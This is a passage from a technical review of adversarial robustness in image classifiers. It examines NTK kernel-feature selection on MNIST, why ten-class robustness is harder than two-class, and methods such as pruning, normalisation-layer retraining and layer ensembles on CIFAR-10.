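For each kernel, the experiment tested one sequence of at most about 30 sets. Testing every set is infeasible, since there are roughly $10^{33}$ ways to choose just ten features out of 10,000. The MNIST result therefore shows that one reasonable ranking failed, but leaves open whether some other subset would have worked. A feasible improvement would be to build the set one feature at a time, always adding the one that most improves the robust accuracy of the whole sum. This would account for redundancy, and would detect features that compensate for each other's weaknesses if at least one of them were already in the set.

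### Do the kernels and the sample size matter?

All five kernels in the selection experiment belong to fully connected networks. Tsilivis and Kempe also scored the individual features of convolutional kernels, but they show no selection results for them. Convolutional networks usually classify images better than fully connected ones, so their kernels would have been a natural next test. One obstacle is that a kernel's derivatives take a lot of computation, and every gradient attack needs them. Tsilivis and Kempe give this computation as their reason for keeping to fairly simple models when plotting the features.

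Some evidence suggests that the choice of kernel matters. Yadav and colleagues used standard training for models with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels and kept all their features. On ten-class tasks, their robust accuracy was in some cases 40 percentage points higher than that of standard neural networks, with nearly the same clean accuracy. These kernels are not NTKs, and the advantage varied with the dataset and the budget. Still, a failure with five closely related kernels is weak evidence about kernels in general.

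The number of training images could also matter. Cagnetta and colleagues, including Tsilivis and Kempe, review a result about two classes of points, each scattered around its own centre in $d$ dimensions. Under certain assumptions about the noise, a single labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt d$. The learned weights equal the true difference between the classes plus sampling noise. The errors from this noise largely cancel across the coordinates of a clean image, but an ℓ∞ attacker can make them all add up.

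This result shows that a sample large enough for good clean accuracy may be too small for robustness. It doesn't imply that 10,000 images are too few for MNIST, where $\sqrt d$ is only 28. Tsilivis and Kempe describe using 50,000 MNIST images in their main-text discussion of single features, so the selection experiment used only a fifth of the available images.

### Weights other than zero and one

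Selection gives each feature a weight of either 0 or 1. Tsilivis and Kempe did not try anything in between, such as keeping a fragile but informative feature at a tenth of its strength. Early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits the data completely, produces weights of this kind. By the training formula in the previous section, the prediction after time $t$ is

$$f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\big(1-e^{-\eta\lambda_it}\big)\,f^{(i)}(x).$$

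Training fits the features with large eigenvalues first, so if these are the robust ones, early stopping is a gradual form of selection.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) provide theoretical support for this idea in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. They study regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class, and assume that the true function is smooth. They prove that NTK networks with early stopping can reach the optimal rate, meaning that their error under attack shrinks as fast with more data as any method's could in the worst case. They also prove that the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the smoothest function (as measured by the kernel) that fits the training data exactly, is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Tsilivis and Kempe took their features from this model.

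However, an optimal rate does not guarantee high accuracy at a particular budget. The wide MNIST networks from the previous section, trained by Tsilivis and Kempe, had almost no robust accuracy at the earliest point plotted, after roughly 100 passes through the training data. Stopping then or later would not have produced a robust classifier. Weights chosen specifically for robustness might do better, but finding them is a form of retraining.

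### Follow-ups

No replication of the selection experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later discussions of the paper focus on its other parts. Cagnetta and colleagues restate the split into robust and non-robust kernel features and show examples of the non-robust ones. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey of attacks that use the NTK, covers the kernel-based perturbations and how well they transfer between models.

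The closest follow-up is a method called Robust Feature Inference, by Singh and colleagues. They applied selection to networks of ordinary size and to all ten classes of CIFAR-10, neither of which the original experiment covered. Their features are directions in the last hidden layer of a trained network. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in that layer, the network's score for class $c$ is $\beta_c^\top\phi(x)$, where $\beta_c$ is a list of learned weights. Singh and colleagues compute the matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the training images, and rate each of its eigenvectors $u_i$, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, by

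$$s_c(u_i)=\lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2 .$$

For CIFAR-10 they keep the ten highest-scoring directions for each class, at most 100 in total, and remove the rest from the final layer's weights. As in the kernel experiment, they do not retrain anything.

The experiment used a standard-trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The attacks were PGD with 40 steps for the ℓ∞ budget and 100 steps for the ℓ2 budget.

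| Test on ten-class CIFAR-10 | Original network | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.28% | 88.53% |
| Direct attack, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 1.02% | 4.35% |
| Direct attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 0.39% | 9.73% |

Selection raised robust accuracy in both tests, but always guessing the same class would have scored 10%. With adversarial training, the same architecture reached 42.20% at the ℓ∞ budget before any selection. The experiment also illustrates why it matters to attack the reduced network directly, since it scored 10.36% against ℓ∞ examples made for the original network, more than twice its accuracy against examples made for itself.

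These results agree with the failure on MNIST, and they come from a more realistic network at the smaller budget of 8/255. However, they do not cleanly test whether the most robust features suffice, because the score $s_c$ involves no attack. Singh and colleagues derive it from a lower bound on robustness, which is a feature's clean correlation with the label minus a penalty for the attack. The penalty is the same whichever directions one keeps, so only the clean correlation affects the ranking. They also show that the directions with the highest robustness scores are the most informative. A direction that predicts the class well but is easy to attack would therefore stay in the model, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe's ranking would have removed it.

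## Why is selection harder with ten classes than with two?

Keeping only the most robust kernel features gave some robustness on cars versus airplanes but failed on the ten MNIST digits. This comparison alone cannot show that the number of classes was responsible, but the kernel formula and experiments on trained networks both give good reasons to expect selection to get harder as classes are added.

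### Different baselines

Raw scores on the two kinds of task are not comparable, because a constant guess scores 50% on two balanced classes and 10% on ten. One simple correction measures how far a score has moved from the baseline towards 100%. With $k$ balanced classes, this is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/k}{1-1/k}.$$

The most robust single features for cars versus airplanes had about 60% robust accuracy, which is 20% of the way from chance (50%) to perfect accuracy. With ten classes, where chance is 10%, the equivalent score is 28%. This comparison makes the two-class result look less impressive, but it doesn't explain why selection failed on MNIST, where the baseline was much easier to beat.

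### Single-feature scores say less with ten classes

As described earlier, a single kernel feature can predict only two of the ten digits, which caps its accuracy at about 20%. Tsilivis and Kempe do not state this limit, but it follows from their formula. If all ten outputs share one kernel, each feature splits into two factors:

$$f^{(i)}(x)=a_i(x)\,c_i,\qquad a_i(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i,\qquad c_i=Y^\top v_i .$$

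Here $c_i$ is a fixed list of ten numbers, one per class, and the image affects only the number $a_i(x)$. The published MNIST plots are consistent with the limit, since their axes for clean and robust accuracy both end at 0.3.

With two classes, a single feature can be a complete classifier, so its robust accuracy is a good indicator of its value. With ten classes, a feature that always predicts the same digit scores 10% and a perfect one scores 20%, so the ranking has to separate features within a much narrower range.

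The score also doesn't capture much of what a feature contributes to a combination. Suppose $a_i(x)$ is reliably positive for five digits and negative for the other five. This feature halves the number of candidates for every image, yet it scores no more than 20%. A feature that separates 0s from 1s but gives no information about the other eight digits can score just as high.

### Few features leave the classes crowded

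A model must combine at least two kernel features to predict all ten classes. If it keeps $r$ features, each class has a list of $r$ numbers (its entries in the kept $c_i$), and the image also has a list of $r$ numbers (the values of $a_i(x)$). The score of a class is the dot product of its list with the image's list.

Two features can in principle be enough to tell ten classes apart. We can picture the classes as evenly spaced points on a circle and the image's two feature values as another point, with the image assigned to the class in the most similar direction. But neighbouring classes are then only 36° apart, so an attacker can change the answer by turning the image's direction slightly more than 18° away from its class. With two classes on opposite sides of the circle, the attacker would need to turn it by more than 90°.

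The table gives the shortest move that changes the prediction for an image that starts at its class's point, a distance of 1 from the centre.

| Number of classes | Features kept | Distance to the nearest wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2, classes evenly spaced on a circle | 0.31 |
| 10 | 9, all classes equally far apart | 0.75 |

These arrangements are idealised, and the most robust features of a real kernel may not come close to them. They do suggest why a ten-class model needs more features, so that selection has to include less robust ones from further down the ranking. In Tsilivis and Kempe's MNIST plots, clean accuracy reaches roughly 80% with about 30 features, far more than any single feature could achieve. The plots don't show how well the kept features separate the classes from each other.

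Error-correcting output codes rely on the same principle. They assign each class a string of binary digits and train one two-class classifier to predict each digit. The model picks the class whose string best matches the predictions, so if the strings differ in many places, an attacker has to change several predictions. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) reports that independent classifiers and well-separated strings both improved robustness against attacks designed for such models. A ranking of individual features does not measure this separation.

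### Each extra class is another way to fail

Suppose a linear model gives class $j$ the score $s_j(x)=w_j^\top x+b_j$. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can reduce the lead of the true class $y$ over a rival $j$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w_y-w_j\|_1$. The prediction therefore survives every permitted attack exactly when

$$s_y(x)-s_j(x)>\varepsilon\,\|w_y-w_j\|_1\quad\text{for every } j\neq y .$$

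The true class has to win one such comparison when there are two classes, and nine when there are ten. If each comparison survives attack on 95% of images, independently of the others, all nine survive on only $0.95^9\approx63\%$. For all nine to survive on 95% of images, each would have to survive on 99.4%.

Independence is only a convenient assumption. Robust accuracy would remain 95% if the failures all occurred on the same images and fall to 55% if they never overlapped. The actual accuracy with the extra rivals lies somewhere between these values, but Tsilivis and Kempe's results do not show where.

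Extra classes also complicate the attack. FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a two-class linear model, but with ten classes the attacker should concentrate on the wrong class that is easiest to push the input towards. The usual cross-entropy loss instead pushes towards a mixture of all the wrong classes. If the kernel outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, softmax gives the right class a probability of 23% and each wrong class 8.5%, so the attack weights all nine equally. Tsilivis and Kempe also derive an attack that targets only the most damaging wrong class, but they report little difference in practice.

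A similar condition applies to neural networks. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) defines $L_k$ as the fastest rate at which the score of class $k$ can change as the pixels change. An image is certain to withstand any attack of size up to $\varepsilon$ if the true class $y$ leads the runner-up by more than $(L_y+\max_k L_k)\,\varepsilon$. The class whose score can change fastest may not be the runner-up, so training against the runner-up alone is not enough.

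Kanai and colleagues therefore tried a loss with a separate term for every class, within ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.4%. They applied it only to the 40% of images in each batch with the smallest leads. Applying it to every image increased the leads further but widened the gap between training and test robustness, and the final result was worse.

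Their baseline results compare ten classes with a hundred. With the same network and budget, ordinary adversarial training gave 48.0% robust and 81.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only 23.7% and 53.0% on CIFAR-100. The ratio of robust to clean accuracy was 59% for ten classes and 45% for a hundred, so robust accuracy fell proportionally more than clean accuracy. However, CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class.

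### Changing only the number of classes

An early experiment in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained networks on increasing numbers of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Networks trained on more classes tended to be less robust, with some random variation. Each added class also brought more training images and lowered the accuracy expected from random guessing, so the trend has several possible causes.

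Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, designed a better-controlled test. They adversarially trained nine versions of an 18-layer network on all of CIFAR-10. The versions differed only in their labels, which ranged from two (one chosen class and everything else) to all ten. At test time, they scored every version on whether it correctly classified images as inside or outside the chosen class. An attack counted only if it moved the network's prediction into or out of that class. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

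Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels grew. It differed little between six and ten labels but was clearly higher with four or two. With standard training, by contrast, more detailed labels slightly raised clean accuracy. Every version was tested on the same task, so neither the chance baseline nor the number of competing classes at test time can explain the fall. The ten-label network may do worse because it uses part of its capacity for boundaries that are irrelevant to the test, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

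This is the best evidence that the number of classes itself matters. But it comes from networks that learned new features through adversarial training, so it does not show how much the number of classes affects selecting features from a standard model.

### Building a ten-class model from two-class ones

Qian and colleagues then built a ten-class classifier called ROBIN from ten adversarially trained networks. Each network separates one class from the other nine, and ROBIN predicts the class whose network gives the highest score. They attacked ROBIN through one network at a time, through the two highest-scoring networks together, and through all ten at once. The table compares a single ten-class network with ROBIN under 20-step PGD, using the strongest of the three attacks on ROBIN.

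| Dataset and network | Budget | Clean, single | Clean, ROBIN | Robust, single | Robust, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 63.3% | 58.5% | 30.3% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
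| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 80.7% | 84.7% | 43.9% | 44.7% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | ℓ2, 2.0 | 98.1% | 97.5% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | ℓ∞, 25/255 | 99.2% | 99.1% | 95.7% | 95.9% |

ROBIN was more robust in every row, but for the larger networks the gain was only about one or two points. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, some gains were much larger, and in one case ROBIN did slightly worse. That attack was weaker than PGD in these tests, so its results are weaker evidence of true robustness.

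Qian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the separate networks having different weaknesses. For ResNet-18, the gradient of the correct class's network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the most similar gradient among the other nine. Attacking all ten networks together fooled ROBIN on 3,641 images, including all but four of the 3,263 that fooled it when they attacked one network at a time.

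Poorly aligned gradients can also make a gradient attack miss adversarial examples. Qian and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which includes a search that needs no gradients, and nobody seems to have re-evaluated ROBIN since. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of even Mądry and colleagues' well-tested CIFAR-10 model by three points, which is more than ROBIN's advantage with the larger networks. ROBIN also uses ten networks where its competitor uses one. Qian and colleagues point out that ResNet-50 was hardly more robust than the smaller ResNet-18, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Still, comparing ROBIN with ten ten-class networks would have been fairer.

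Splitting the ten-class problem into simpler ones did not always help. Combining classifiers for each pair of classes lost a lot of clean accuracy. A two-stage model that first separated animals from objects and then picked the exact class was less robust than a single network. This fits the argument about rivals, since an attacker can defeat a two-stage model by breaking either stage.

### Are ten classes simply too close together?

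More classes might make robustness impossible if an attacker could turn images from different classes into the same image, since no classifier could then classify them all correctly. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* by looking for such conflicts among training images and computing bounds on the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

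Suppose we have one image from each of three classes, all equally likely. If an attacker can make any two of them identical but never all three, a classifier can be right half the time by guessing between the two possible classes. If the attacker can make all three identical, the classifier can be right only a third of the time. Extra classes therefore make the problem harder in this way when attackers can often make images from three or more classes identical.

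On the ten-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, these conflicts hardly mattered at the ℓ2 budgets used in practice, and the lowest possible error was close to zero. Even at a budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, six times the budget in the ROBIN experiments, adding millions of three-way and four-way conflicts did not change the lower bound on the error. But with just three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), adversarial training could not get the error much below 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Always guessing the same class gives an error of 67%. Dai and colleagues note that this gap between the achieved and lowest possible error is much larger than the one earlier work found for two classes, and conclude that current training methods struggle more as classes are added.

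So overlap between the classes does not explain the difficulty at these budgets. But the ideal classifier can be any function, including one that memorises the training images, so it may fail on new ones. Dai and colleagues also considered only ℓ2 attacks, whereas the selection experiment allowed ℓ∞ changes of 0.3 on MNIST.

They also tried to estimate the ten-class limit from the 45 two-class problems it contains, but the resulting bound was much too optimistic because it assumes the attacker chooses a rival class before seeing the image. A real attacker can choose whichever rival is easiest to reach from that image, so good results on every pair of classes do not guarantee a good result on all ten.

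### What one-class classification adds

A one-class classifier decides whether an input belongs to one class of interest, even when the other inputs are of kinds it has never seen. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained three small models to detect drones, with birds and airliners among the negative examples. Each model had a fixed, pre-trained image encoder and a trainable final part.

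An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25, taken from earlier multiclass work, had little effect on these models. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 had a mild effect, and raising the ℓ∞ budget to 0.25 made performance almost random. Lau and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more robust because the task was easier, but leave this to future work. The images and models also differed from those in the earlier studies. If the drone images were 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for such encoders, the same ℓ2 budget spread evenly across the pixels would change each one by a seventh as much as on a CIFAR-10 image.

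Their other finding is more relevant to selection. They gave each image a random label, perturbed it so that the original model would predict that label, and trained a new model on these images. It could do well on unseen images altered in the same way only if the non-robust features predicted their labels. With attacks of 0.25 and 0.5, two of the three model types scored almost perfectly, and the third did no better than chance. Some non-robust features may therefore carry no useful information, and deleting them would not reduce clean accuracy. It's unclear from only three models and one main task whether such features are more common when there are fewer classes.

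### What a direct test would need

Nobody seems to have tested whether crowding or the number of rivals caused the MNIST failure, though both would be fairly easy to check. The lists $c_i$ are by-products of the original computation and would show how far apart the kept features place the digits. Recording which digit each successful attack produced would show whether failures came from a few similar pairs, such as 4 and 9, or from all nine rivals. One could also score each feature by how much it improves the weakest comparison in the current set. If that ranking worked on MNIST, it would mean that the features were good enough and that the original failure came from how Tsilivis and Kempe chose among them.

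## Do other ways of reusing a standard model's features work better?

Tsilivis and Kempe deleted kernel features and left the rest unchanged. Others have reused standard networks more freely, by removing directions from one layer, deleting individual weights throughout the network or retraining a small share of the parameters. Several of these methods give far more robustness than selecting kernel features did. But these methods use adversarial examples to decide what to change, so it is hard to tell how much of the robustness was already in the standard model.

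### Projecting the last layer onto fewer directions

Robust Feature Inference, the method by Singh and colleagues described earlier, changes the model the least. It only removes directions from the last layer, with no retraining. On CIFAR-10, a standard network modified this way still had robust accuracy below the 10% that always guessing the same class would achieve.

One likely reason is that the last layer has few distinct features to choose from. Singh and colleagues point to neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of all images in a class converge to almost the same point if training continues after the training error has nearly reached zero. With ten classes, this leaves only about ten important directions, and the eigenvalues in their networks do drop sharply after the tenth. Each of these directions sums up much of what the network has computed about the classes, so it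 probably combines robust and non-robust evidence, which a projection can only keep or remove together.

Singh and colleagues also applied the method to networks that were already adversarially trained. The table shows accuracy before and after projection for four versions of adversarial training. Interpolated adversarial training adds a loss on blends of clean images, and TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness.

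| Training of the ResNet-18 | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | 91.86% → 91.26% | 44.76% → 46.95% | 62.53% → 64.31% |
| Carlini–Wagner loss | 85.16% → 84.91% | 40.12% → 42.33% | 55.18% → 56.68% |
| TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

Projection raised robust accuracy by between 0.4 and 2.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Nearly all the robustness in these networks therefore came from adversarial training. The choice of layer also mattered, since projecting the second-to-last layer reduced the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 42.20% to 36.06%.

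Gains this small are hard to verify. A model's score under AutoAttack cannot exceed its score under any one of its component attacks. Yet for one published CIFAR-10 model, Singh and colleagues report 53.42% under AutoAttack and 50.12% under one of its components. Projection raised the AutoAttack score to 54.64%, a gain much smaller than this inconsistency. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model they tested, projection changed the score from 67.31% to 67.29%, or to 67.50% with the best-performing number of directions.

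The reported gains are larger after temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's class scores by one constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. With scaling, projection raised the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 42.96% to 50.08%. But rescaling the scores doesn't change which class the network picks, and it can weaken gradient attacks, so the extra gain is probably not real robustness.

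### Deleting half of the weights

Pruning, which deletes individual weights, has produced much higher robust accuracy. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) started with a standard VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, with 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They deleted half of its weights and left the others unchanged. The resulting sub-network had 43.5% robust accuracy at 8/255 against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with 51.9% for full adversarial training of the same architecture. Measured from the 10% baseline, pruning achieved about 80% of the gain from adversarial training.

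The important detail is how they chose the weights. Let $\theta$ be the $N$ trained weights and $m$ a mask with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. The search looks for

$$\hat m=\arg\min_{m\in\{0,1\}^N}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta\odot m,\,x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|m\|_0\le k,$$

where $\theta\odot m$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, $k$ is the number of weights to keep and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on PGD adversarial examples.

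Sehwag and colleagues applied adversarial training to the mask instead of the weights. Gradient descent cannot adjust the mask's zeros and ones directly, so they gave every weight an importance score, initially proportional to the weight itself. At each step, the network predicts using only the $k$ weights whose scores have the largest magnitude. The gradient then updates the scores of all the weights, including those currently switched off, so these can return.

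Deleting weights to obtain a sub-network also differs from feature selection as defined earlier, which keeps some features exactly as the model learned them. Deleting a weight in an early layer changes the feature it contributes to and every later feature that depends on that one, so the sub-network computes different features even though its remaining weights are unchanged.

A mask can greatly change what a network computes. There are roughly $2^N$ ways to keep half of $N$ weights, and these networks can have millions of weights. Sehwag and colleagues adapted their search from work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who found sub-networks with high clean accuracy inside networks with random weights. Because those weights had never been trained, the search itself must have created the useful features.

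An experiment in the opposite direction supports this reading. Sehwag and colleagues searched the adversarially trained VGG-16, which had 82.7% clean accuracy, for the half of its weights that gave the best clean accuracy. That half scored 94.1%, almost as much as the standard network. Since deleting weights can add more than 11 points of clean accuracy to a robust network, it may also build robust features that the standard network never had. We can't credit the 43.5% to standard training without knowing how well the same search does on random weights.

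They also replaced the adversarial loss with one based on randomised smoothing, a method that trains on noisy images and averages predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Pruning the standard network with this loss gave a sub-network with 53.0% verified robust accuracy, which the smoothing method guarantees with high probability against every attack within the budget. The budget was only 2/255, a quarter of the one above, and the averaging provides part of the protection. Still, a search guided by noise can also find a useful sub-network at small budgets.

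Pruning worked less well when it removed whole filters, the units of a convolutional network, instead of individual weights. In an adversarially trained VGG-16, robust accuracy was 51.4% after deleting half of the weights and 38.0% after deleting half of the filters. The comparison is not quite fair, since removing half of the filters removes more than half of the weights. But it suggests that robust and fragile computations are easier to separate within units than between them.

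### Retraining only the normalisation layers

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, retrained a very small part of a standard network and included a control with random features. Batch normalisation is a step that standardises the output of each channel, a channel being the map of responses that one filter produces. It subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $s$ and shift $t$:

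$$\mathrm{BN}(z)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}\;z+\Big(t-\frac{s\,\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}\Big),$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. These layers can strengthen, weaken or switch off a channel, but they cannot change the pattern to which its filter responds. In the 20-layer ResNet that Walter and colleagues used, the scales and shifts make up only 0.15% of the parameters.

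The network was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its filters were then frozen, and its normalisation layers were fitted to adversarial examples from ten-step PGD at 8/255. The control was fitted the same way, but its frozen filters still had their random starting weights. The robust accuracies below were measured with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

| Parts fitted to adversarial examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
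|---|---|---|
| None (standard network) | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Means and standard deviations | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| Scales and shifts | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Means, standard deviations, scales and shifts | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| All of these plus the first and last layers | 73.1% | 31.8% |
| Normalisation layers on random filters | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| Whole network, from scratch | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Tuning the complete normalisation layers recovered about 60% of the robust accuracy that full adversarial training adds above the 10% baseline, so standard filters can support moderate robustness. However, the tuning also lowered clean accuracy by more than 25 points, to well below that of the adversarially trained network.

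In the control, the same procedure failed on random filters, which suggests that standard training contributed something. But 2.0% is less than a constant guess would score, and a network trained against attacks should at least match a constant guess, so the optimisation may have failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the filters. The network was also fairly small, whereas earlier work that got good clean accuracy from random filters and trained normalisation layers used very deep networks, which have many more filters.

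Walter and colleagues think the tuned layers work by switching off some of the fragile features. Their evidence is that the average multiplier on a channel (the fraction in front of $z$ above) was 0.177 lower after tuning. This fits their explanation, but the average would also fall if some multipliers became negative, which would invert a channel instead of switching it off. Every change also alters the input to the next layer, so the later features are no longer the ones that standard training produced.

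They conclude that closing the remaining 12-point gap requires new robust features, which only adversarial training from scratch can provide. The experiment does not establish this, because scales and shifts are a very restricted way to recombine filters, and a less restricted method might have achieved more robustness with the same filters. HYDRA's search pruned weights without changing the rest and came closer to full adversarial training, although the two studies used different architectures and attacks.

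### Retraining only the last layer

A simpler approach would be to keep all the hidden layers and train a new last layer on adversarial examples. Walter and colleagues tried something close to this when they updated the means and standard deviations on adversarial examples and then also trained the last layer. Training the last layer did not help.

Training a new last layer on a standard model's features probably won't add much robustness, because the last layer receives only the activations of the layer before it. If a small change to a photograph of a dog can produce the same activations as a photograph of a cat, then every possible last layer, including an adversarially trained one, must give the altered dog photograph and the cat photograph the same label.

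Such changes seem easy to find in standard networks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, started from one CIFAR-10 image and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer responded as it did to a different image. The less robust the network, the more the result still looked like the starting image. They set no fixed limit on the size of the change, so this illustrates the problem but does not show how often it occurs at 8/255.

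### Robust and non-robust features overlap

Springer and colleagues mainly studied what non-robust features respond to. They define a feature as a single unit in the last hidden layer. A non-robust unit might respond to a statistical quirk of the dataset that has nothing to do with the object in the picture. Or it might respond to a small part of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust unit responds to the shape of the whole dog. In the second case, they call the two features entangled because both depend on the same underlying pattern.

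To test whether robust and non-robust features are entangled, they trained a classifier to rely on non-robust features and tested it on images in which only robust features should be informative. The training images were perturbed towards random labels, as in the one-class experiments described earlier. They made each new test image by adjusting an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it in nearly the same way as to an original test image. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the classifier should have done no better than chance.

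Robust features in the training images can still correlate somewhat with the random labels. To control for this, Springer and colleagues trained another classifier after giving all images of each class the same wrong label. Robust features then point to the wrong class at test time, so any accuracy above chance must come from non-robust features.

The table gives the range of accuracies on test sets made with networks adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. ImageNet-9 is a set of small photographs of nine kinds of animal.

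| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 11.1% |
| Standard training | 56.3–75.1% | 47.2–63.4% |
| Random labels | 21.4–23.4% | 24.6–31.4% |
| Fixed wrong labels (control) | 12.8–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |

On ImageNet-9, the control scored about twice chance, which is good evidence of entanglement. On CIFAR-10, which most of the experiments in this section use, it scored only three or four points above chance. However, robust features lower the control's score, so the score is a lower bound on the effect.

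The standard network did well on these test sets, so it responds to many of the patterns that robust networks use. But Springer and colleagues did not attack it on these images, so its accuracy does not show that those responses would withstand an attack.

Entanglement makes selecting whole units less attractive. A unit that responds to the texture of a dog's nose provides real evidence of a dog, and deleting the unit removes that evidence along with the vulnerability. If the unit also responds to the dog's overall shape, selection has to keep or delete both responses together. Springer and colleagues show that the patterns overlap in the images, but not that single units mix them. If units do mix them, a method has to change the weights leading into a unit, as HYDRA's pruning does. According to the feature purification theory, adversarial training makes this kind of correction.

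### Combining the layers of a pre-trained network

One can also try keeping the fragile features and limiting their influence by combining several predictions. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) took a 152-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, without adversarial examples. The network receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. Linear classifiers then predict the class from several of the network's layers.

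Fort and Lakshminarayanan used several layers because an attack on the final output does not fully mislead the earlier ones. When an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the activations in the intermediate layers still mostly indicate a dog. To combine the layers' predictions, they first subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, and then subtract each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. For each class, they take the median or $k$-th highest of the resulting scores instead of the average, so that one confidently wrong layer cannot decide the outcome.

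The method's reported robust accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255 were about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. These results would have matched the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and beaten them on CIFAR-100.

An independent test by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, overturned this result. They trained the models from the released code and measured robust accuracies of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack. An attack designed for this defence reduced these to about 11% and 14%. (An earlier version of their report contained wrong numbers because a bug allowed perturbations larger than the budget.) They used only 100 test images per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error. The method does no better than a constant guess on CIFAR-10, but keeps a little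 robustness on CIFAR-100, where a constant guess scores 1%.

The observation about intermediate layers has the same weakness as the transfer attacks in the kernel experiment. The attack targets only the final output, so the intermediate layers' resistance to it is weak evidence of how well they would resist an attack on all the layers together.

### Where the adversarial examples enter

The table compares the four methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, starting from networks without adversarial training.

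| Study | Change to the network | Use of adversarial examples | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Remove directions from the last layer | None | 4.4% |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | Retrain on noisy copies, combine layers | None | about 11% |
| Walter and colleagues | Retrain the normalisation layers | To fit the layers | 29.5% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Delete half of the weights | To choose the weights | 43.5% |

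Of the four methods, only the two that used adversarial examples clearly beat the 10% baseline. The architectures and attacks differ too much for exact comparisons, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of this size. HYDRA's 43.5% might fall by a few points under AutoAttack, as the figure for Mądry and colleagues' model did, but it would still be far above the baseline.

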